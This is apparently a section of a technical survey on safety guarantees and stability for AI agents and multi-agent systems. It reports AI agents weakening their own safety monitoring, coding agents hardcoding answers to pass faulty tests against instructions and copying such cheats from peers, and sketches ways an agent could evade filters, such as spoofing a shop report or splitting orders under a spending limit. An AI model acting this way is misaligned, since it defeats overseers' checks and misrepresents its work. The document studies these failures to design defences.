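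A simplified example shows how a proof can cover every controller. Let V be the attacker's advantage. Suppose the weakest action in the catalogue multiplies V by 0.8 each round, the strongest multiplies it by 0.4, and the attacker can add at most 1. In the long run, V is at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 if the agent always picks the weakest action, and at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, if it always picks the strongest. Any mixture of choices also leaves V at or below 5 in the long run. This proof requires every action in the catalogue to be safe, whereas the robot's filter needed only one safe command at each state because it could reject the others. The requirement is stronger, but the designer can check it in advance.

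Prinos and colleagues report that the certified properties held comfortably on 282 attack graphs from real companies. In tests on paired records of attacks and defences, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cut the attacker's expected payoff by 59% compared with a simple program that always took the action that looked best at the time. The result was identical in all 40 runs, at four temperatures. The architecture kept both this agent and one using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 within the catalogue, but the Haiku agent settled on worse defences in another 40 runs.

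Horizon3 (2026), the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, adds that the work drew on 161 organizations and that the agent usually settled after about three rounds. It also says the mathematics shows that the system remains stable "even when attackers try new tactics". That claim is broader than the theorem described in the paper's abstract, which covers attackers who choose from a catalogue. They may combine listed moves in new ways, but the theorem does not cover kinds of attack missing from the catalogue. Horizon3 sells the product, so its account also needs outside confirmation.

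Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but it doesn't check that the definitions describe the company's network. If the attack graph omits a forgotten server, the proof is still correct, but an intruder can still get in through that server. The theorem also doesn't cover the language model's reasoning, so it can hold for a weak model as well as a strong one. The drawback is that the agent can't use a response that isn't in the catalogue, even in an emergency where it would be the right one.

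### Measurements the agent cannot alter

Two related proofs for software agents explicitly state a condition that all these methods share. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a solver checks each proposed action against human-written safety rules. If the action would break a rule, the software blocks it and the state stays as it was. Otherwise, the action goes ahead and the next state also satisfies the rules. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore stays in safe states after any number of steps, even if the language model is adversarial. The proof assumes that the rules and the record of the current state sit in an isolated part of the system that the model cannot reach.

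It also assumes that nothing changes when the software blocks an action. That assumption is reasonable for a file system with no other users, but it fails for the car, which keeps moving and needs a recovery action.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) likewise allows for an attacker controlling the model, provided that every relevant effect passes through the enforcement software and the software correctly identifies what each action does. A shopping agent could break the second assumption without tampering with the filter. If the filter enforces a $50 spending limit by checking only the current cart, the agent can place two $40 orders.

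All three approaches require that the agent be unable to alter the measurement or the filter. An engineer may be able to bound the error of a robot's faulty rangefinder and allow for it. But if the agent chooses the error, the error is unbounded unless something else restricts the agent.

| | Text filters | ReGuard | Network defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | Hidden states or tokens with an acceptable score | States from which failure is avoidable | States of the modelled network with a bounded Lyapunov function |
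| Measurement | A trained classifier | Values learned from text descriptions | Security sensors and an estimate based on them |
| What is proved | The score stays acceptable in a simplified model | Nothing | Stability for every choice from the catalogue |
| What the agent must not alter | The classifier and the code that corrects the model | The descriptions and the filter's weights | The catalogue, the tools, and the sensors except through approved settings |

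An agent may have a reason to interfere with a safety filter even if nobody trained it to cause harm, because the filter can block a step that would help it complete its task. Changing the reading the filter relies on would let the agent take that step. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents using its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

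The condition is especially hard for BarrierSteer to meet because its sensor reads the agent's own hidden states. Further training can change how the model represents harmful text, so an old barrier may give wrong scores even if its code hasn't changed. Developers would have to retrain and test the barrier after each update. If they trained the model to get good scores from the barrier, it might learn to produce harmful text from hidden states that the barrier classes as safe.

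ReGuard has a different weak point because its filter, in its general form, takes both observations and the agent's recent actions as input, and a language agent's actions are text. An agent that could write "payment cancelled" where a report from the shop belonged might change the filter's estimated value without changing the bill. This could not happen in the driving test because the simulator wrote a new description at every step. For a shopping agent, the equivalent would be for the filter to read the balance directly from the bank through an account that the agent cannot use.

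The network-defence agent shows that the condition can allow exceptions. Horizon3 reports that the agent improved observability by a factor of 4.7 by adjusting what the security software recorded. The agent was changing its own measurements, but only through settings in the catalogue. A proof can allow this if it covers the effect of each setting. A setting that recorded less could make an attack seem to subside because the sensors had stopped reporting it, so the catalogue would have to exclude that setting or the proof would have to account for the missing data.

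For files and networks, engineers can meet the condition with familiar security methods. They can run the filter on a separate machine, deny the agent write access to the filter's records, and send every action through the filter. They also have to close indirect routes, such as a script that the agent schedules to run later without a check. These methods don't protect a measurement that consists of a user's own judgement, because an assistant has to communicate with its user to be useful.

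## Many agents that influence one another

A safety filter covers one agent, and its proof assumes a limit on what that agent's surroundings can do. In a group, each agent's surroundings include the other agents' outputs, so whether the limit holds for one agent depends on how the others react to that agent.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Take two copies of the reactor with k = 0.6, in which any excess heat halves every minute. Put them side by side, so that each degree of excess in one adds 0.6 degrees to the other in the next minute. If x and y are the two excesses,

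x(next) = 0.5·x + 0.6·y

y(next) = 0.6·x + 0.5·y.

The coefficients form a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies certain combinations of x and y without changing their proportions. If x and y are equal, both grow by a factor of 1.1 a minute. If they are opposite, the factor is −0.1. One eigenvalue larger than 1 is enough to make the pair unstable. Suppose only the first reactor starts too hot:

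| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | 10 | 5 | 6.1 | 6.65 | 13 | 587 |
| Second reactor | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6.66 | 13 | 587 |

In the first minute, the first reactor cools from 10 degrees to 5, just as it would alone. After that both heat up.

Each reactor's own guarantee is correct. Each is input-to-state stable, and a disturbance of at most d degrees a minute leaves it with a long-run excess of at most 2d. The disturbance to the first reactor is 0.6·y, so x eventually stays within 1.2 times the largest y. Likewise, y eventually stays within 1.2 times the largest x. Each bound depends on the other, and together they put no limit on x or y. Du and Chan's bounded-disturbance template would have the same circularity in a group of agents.

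The small-gain theorem guarantees that the pair settles if the product of the two gains is less than 1. Here both gains are 1.2, so the condition fails. With a coupling of 0.3 instead of 0.6, each gain would be 0.6. Then x would eventually stay within 0.36 times its own largest value, and repeating the argument shows that x goes to zero. The condition limits only the product, so one gain can be large if the other is small enough. Some stable pairs also fail the condition. If heat in the second reactor cooled the first by 0.6 degrees instead of warming it, the gains would be the same, but the pair would settle. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) adds a test based on phase, the timing of the response, which can certify some loops that fail the gain condition.

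Stability also depends on the number of reactors. Suppose each reactor warms every other by 0.1 degrees per degree of excess. When all n are equally hot, the excess changes by a factor of 0.5 + 0.1·(n − 1). It shrinks with five reactors, stays constant with six and grows with seven. Checking the reactors in pairs would miss this instability, since the gains in each pair multiply to only 0.04.

Retraining has a similar condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites a 2023 result by Narang and colleagues, in which several learners retrain on data that all of them influence. If learner i has loop gain ρᵢ, retraining converges provided that

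√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

Three learners, each with a gain of 0.5, satisfy this condition, but four do not, even though each would easily pass the test for a single learner. Stable mixtures of models exist for any number of no-regret learners, even when this condition fails.

### Learners that predict the same outcome

Speed can destabilize a group as well. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, consider learners such as hedge funds that all predict the same price and move it by trading on their predictions. Each learner predicts y as a weighted sum of features x, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If learner i has weights θᵢ and influence λᵢ (for a fund, its capital), the outcome is

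y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ)·x + noise.

Predictions therefore push the outcome in the opposite direction. In each round, every learner multiplies each of its weights by e^(−η·slope), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The slope is the rate at which the learner's squared error changes with that weight, and the learning rate η controls how fast the weights change.

In this model, unlike the lender's, the stable models are also the optimal ones. Under some technical conditions, Piliouras and Yu prove that all the learners converge to them if their learning rates are low enough and not too unequal. The theorem doesn't specify how low the rates must be. A second theorem covers learners with two features and a shared learning rate. However small that rate is, the system becomes chaotic once the total influence L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is large enough.

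Chaos here follows Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's definition. A system is chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again.

In the simulation, the two features have variances of 3 and 7, and all learners share one model with weight p on the first feature. The update becomes

p(next) = p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(α·(p − 0.7))), where α = 20·η·(1 + L).

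The equilibrium is p = 0.7. Each round multiplies a small deviation from it by 1 − 0.21·α, so it is stable only while α is below about 9.5. With η = 0.05 and a start at 0.2, the formula gives:

| Total influence L | Factor near 0.7 | p in the first five rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 9 | −1.1 | 0.97, 0.71, 0.69, 0.71, 0.69 | Alternates between 0.57 and 0.83 |
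| 14 | −2.15 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 | Chaotic |

The second row looks almost settled after five rounds. Piliouras and Yu ran the case in the third row, and it stayed chaotic when the learner had to estimate the slopes from samples.

Their proof depends on finding a path that rises in its first round but is below its starting point after the third. Such a path implies chaos and cycles of every length. With η = 0.05, one exists at L = 17, where p goes from 0.19 to 0.9996, then to 0.912, then to 0.186. None exists at L = 14, so the evidence for chaos there comes from the simulation. Assuming a shared model is less restrictive than it looks, because in this example learners that start with different models gradually become alike.

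A learner with an influence of 1 is stable alone at any learning rate up to 0.24, but fourteen such learners together are chaotic at a learning rate of 0.05. Testing one learner alone therefore can't reveal this chaos.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Language agents can influence one another without retraining, by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. A typical cheat was code that recognized the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

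When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' previous submissions in a record that labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a cheating submission labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest submissions.

Members of a live team might cheat for other reasons, so Vaid also ran controlled comparisons. These results come from three experiments on one model:

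| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No record, but a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized its author | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

Acceptance clearly acts as permission, since one sentence about it was enough to make some agents start cheating. But marking a cheat as rejected doesn't undo the effect of seeing it. Vaid's other explanation is that the record gives agents a method. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, and the recorded cheat shows how to pass it, whether it is labeled accepted or rejected.

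The effect also depends on the model. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

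Copying from the planted cheater can't explain all of this. Eleven percent of a network's 191 free agents is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated with an empty record. Signs that a task can't be done honestly therefore also encourage cheating. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

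### A threshold for copying

Epidemiologists have a stability condition that suits this kind of spread. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) derives it for new words, and the same argument works for cheating. Suppose that each cheating neighbour turns an honest agent into a cheater at rate β, and that cheaters give up at rate μ. If pᵢ is the probability that agent i is cheating,

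dpᵢ/dt = β·(1 − pᵢ)·(sum of p over i's neighbours) − μ·pᵢ.

While cheating is rare, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1 and the system is nearly linear. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, and let ρ(W) be its largest eigenvalue. The fastest-growing pattern of cheating then grows at the rate β·ρ(W) − μ, so a cheating-free group is asymptotically stable if

(β/μ)·ρ(W) < 1.

If every agent has four neighbours, ρ(W) is 4, so cheaters must give up cheating at more than four times the rate at which each neighbour copies them.

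| Copying rate β | Giving-up rate μ | (β/μ)·4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per round | 0.3 per round | 0.67 | A few cheaters die out |
| 0.05 per round | 0.1 per round | 2 | Cheating grows until half the group cheats |

The average number of neighbours can understate ρ(W). A coordinator connected to 16 workers who have no other links also gives ρ(W) = 4, although the agents have fewer than two neighbours on average.

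Agents sometimes cheat without copying anyone, so even a stable group may never be free of cheating. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to calculate how much copying adds. If each cheater leads R others to cheat on average, and R is below 1, one spontaneous cheater results in an average of 1/(1 − R) cheaters, including the first. That is about 3 cheaters when R is 0.67 and 20 when R is 0.95.

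In Vaid's networks, the connections are known but β and μ are not. The 44% includes agents with several cheating neighbours and agents who were already cheating, so it isn't a copying rate. A planted cheater that never stops can raise cheating to a plateau in a group that would recover without it, so the rise from 11% to 30% doesn't show that the threshold was crossed. Removing the planted cheater partway through would show whether cheating dies out. Wu and colleagues also list contact and recovery rates as quantities that still need experiments on whole clusters of agents.

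Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, did estimate a threshold, for agents working in a chain. Each agent sees k submissions that passed the tests in the previous round. If a small fraction x of these are cheats, the agent sees one with a probability of about k·x. Let θ₁ be its chance of cheating after seeing exactly one, and u₀ its chance of passing the tests when it has seen none. The next fraction of cheats is then about R·x, with

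R = k·θ₁/u₀.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the copied code contained comments justifying the cheat, and cheating grew along the chain. On the full set of tasks, R was below 1 and cheating declined. Cheating spreads more on hard tasks partly because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. The ranking of models also differed from Vaid's, so a model's resistance in one setting is weak evidence of its resistance in another. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%.

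The threshold concerns small outbreaks, and it can be falsely reassuring if agents need several examples before they copy. Suppose copying depends on the square of the share p who cheat, so that

dp/dt = 0.5·p²·(1 − p) − 0.1·p.

A small outbreak of cheating always dies out, but if more than 28% of the group cheat, the share of cheaters climbs to 72%. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured this kind of response in two small open models deciding whether to believe a claim. Claims spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. Once every agent believed a claim, the remaining agents kept believing it after those who had pushed it were removed.

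Cheating in Vaid's experiments looks more like simple contagion. One example was usually enough to spread it, and it reached slightly more agents in random networks than in clustered ones (34% versus 26%), though the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

### What can keep a group stable

Designers can act on the connections, the speed of updates or the strength of each influence.

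| Measure | Condition | What someone has to know | What someone has to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer connections | ρ(W) below μ/β | Who reads whose output, and both rates | No other channels between agents |
| Slower updates | η below 0.476/(1 + L) in Piliouras and Yu's example | The total influence of all learners | A speed limit for every learner |
| Shared stability margins | The influences on each agent add up to less than its margin | Each agent's margin | Each agent's share, revised when another joins |
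| Small gains | The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of gains is below 1 | A bound on every gain | That learning does not push a gain past its bound |

Limiting connections between agents is the easiest approach to understand. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimate that an idea which passes between agents with probability p tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than five when p = 0.2. In their six-agent coding teams, ideas spread much less when the first agent with the idea could message only one teammate. But a designer's diagram may not show every connection. Wu and colleagues found that supposedly separate agents in one widely used coding-agent setup could exchange data over a shared network.

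Shared margins work like the stability budget for a self-modifying agent, except that other agents use up part of it. A reactor whose excess halves every minute on its own has a margin of 0.5. If the influences on every reactor add up to less than that, the largest excess in the group must shrink each minute. When each neighbour has an influence of 0.1, this condition holds for up to four neighbours per reactor.

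This rule is stricter than the full small-gain condition, but it lets each operator check only their own agent. *Small-gain analysis of exponential incremental input/output-to-state stability for large-scale distributed systems* (2026) similarly splits verification into problems whose size depends only on individual subsystems, though the combined gains must still be small enough. *A Small-Gain-Like Framework for Large-Signal Stability Evaluation of Multi-Converter Systems* (2026) applies such a condition to connected power converters, with a guarantee that holds only while the angles between them stay within certain limits. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends the method from stability to safety.

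Nobody has measured such gains for language agents in general, so the available remedies act on copying directly. Hu and colleagues calculated that cheating among the Gemini agents would decline if about 53% of the candidate submissions were honest solutions from outside the chain. In their experiment, cheating grew when no such solutions were added, persisted when they made up 36% of the candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%. However, they selected the honest solutions with a stricter test, and a developer who had such a test could use it to reject cheating submissions.

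Warnings take less work, and they reduced cheating in Vaid's experiment. When one of six teammates in an unlabelled record had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Timing matters, though, because 82% still cheated when the warning came after the record showed the cheat had been accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Someone has to write those tests correctly and keep them where the agents can't read or change them.
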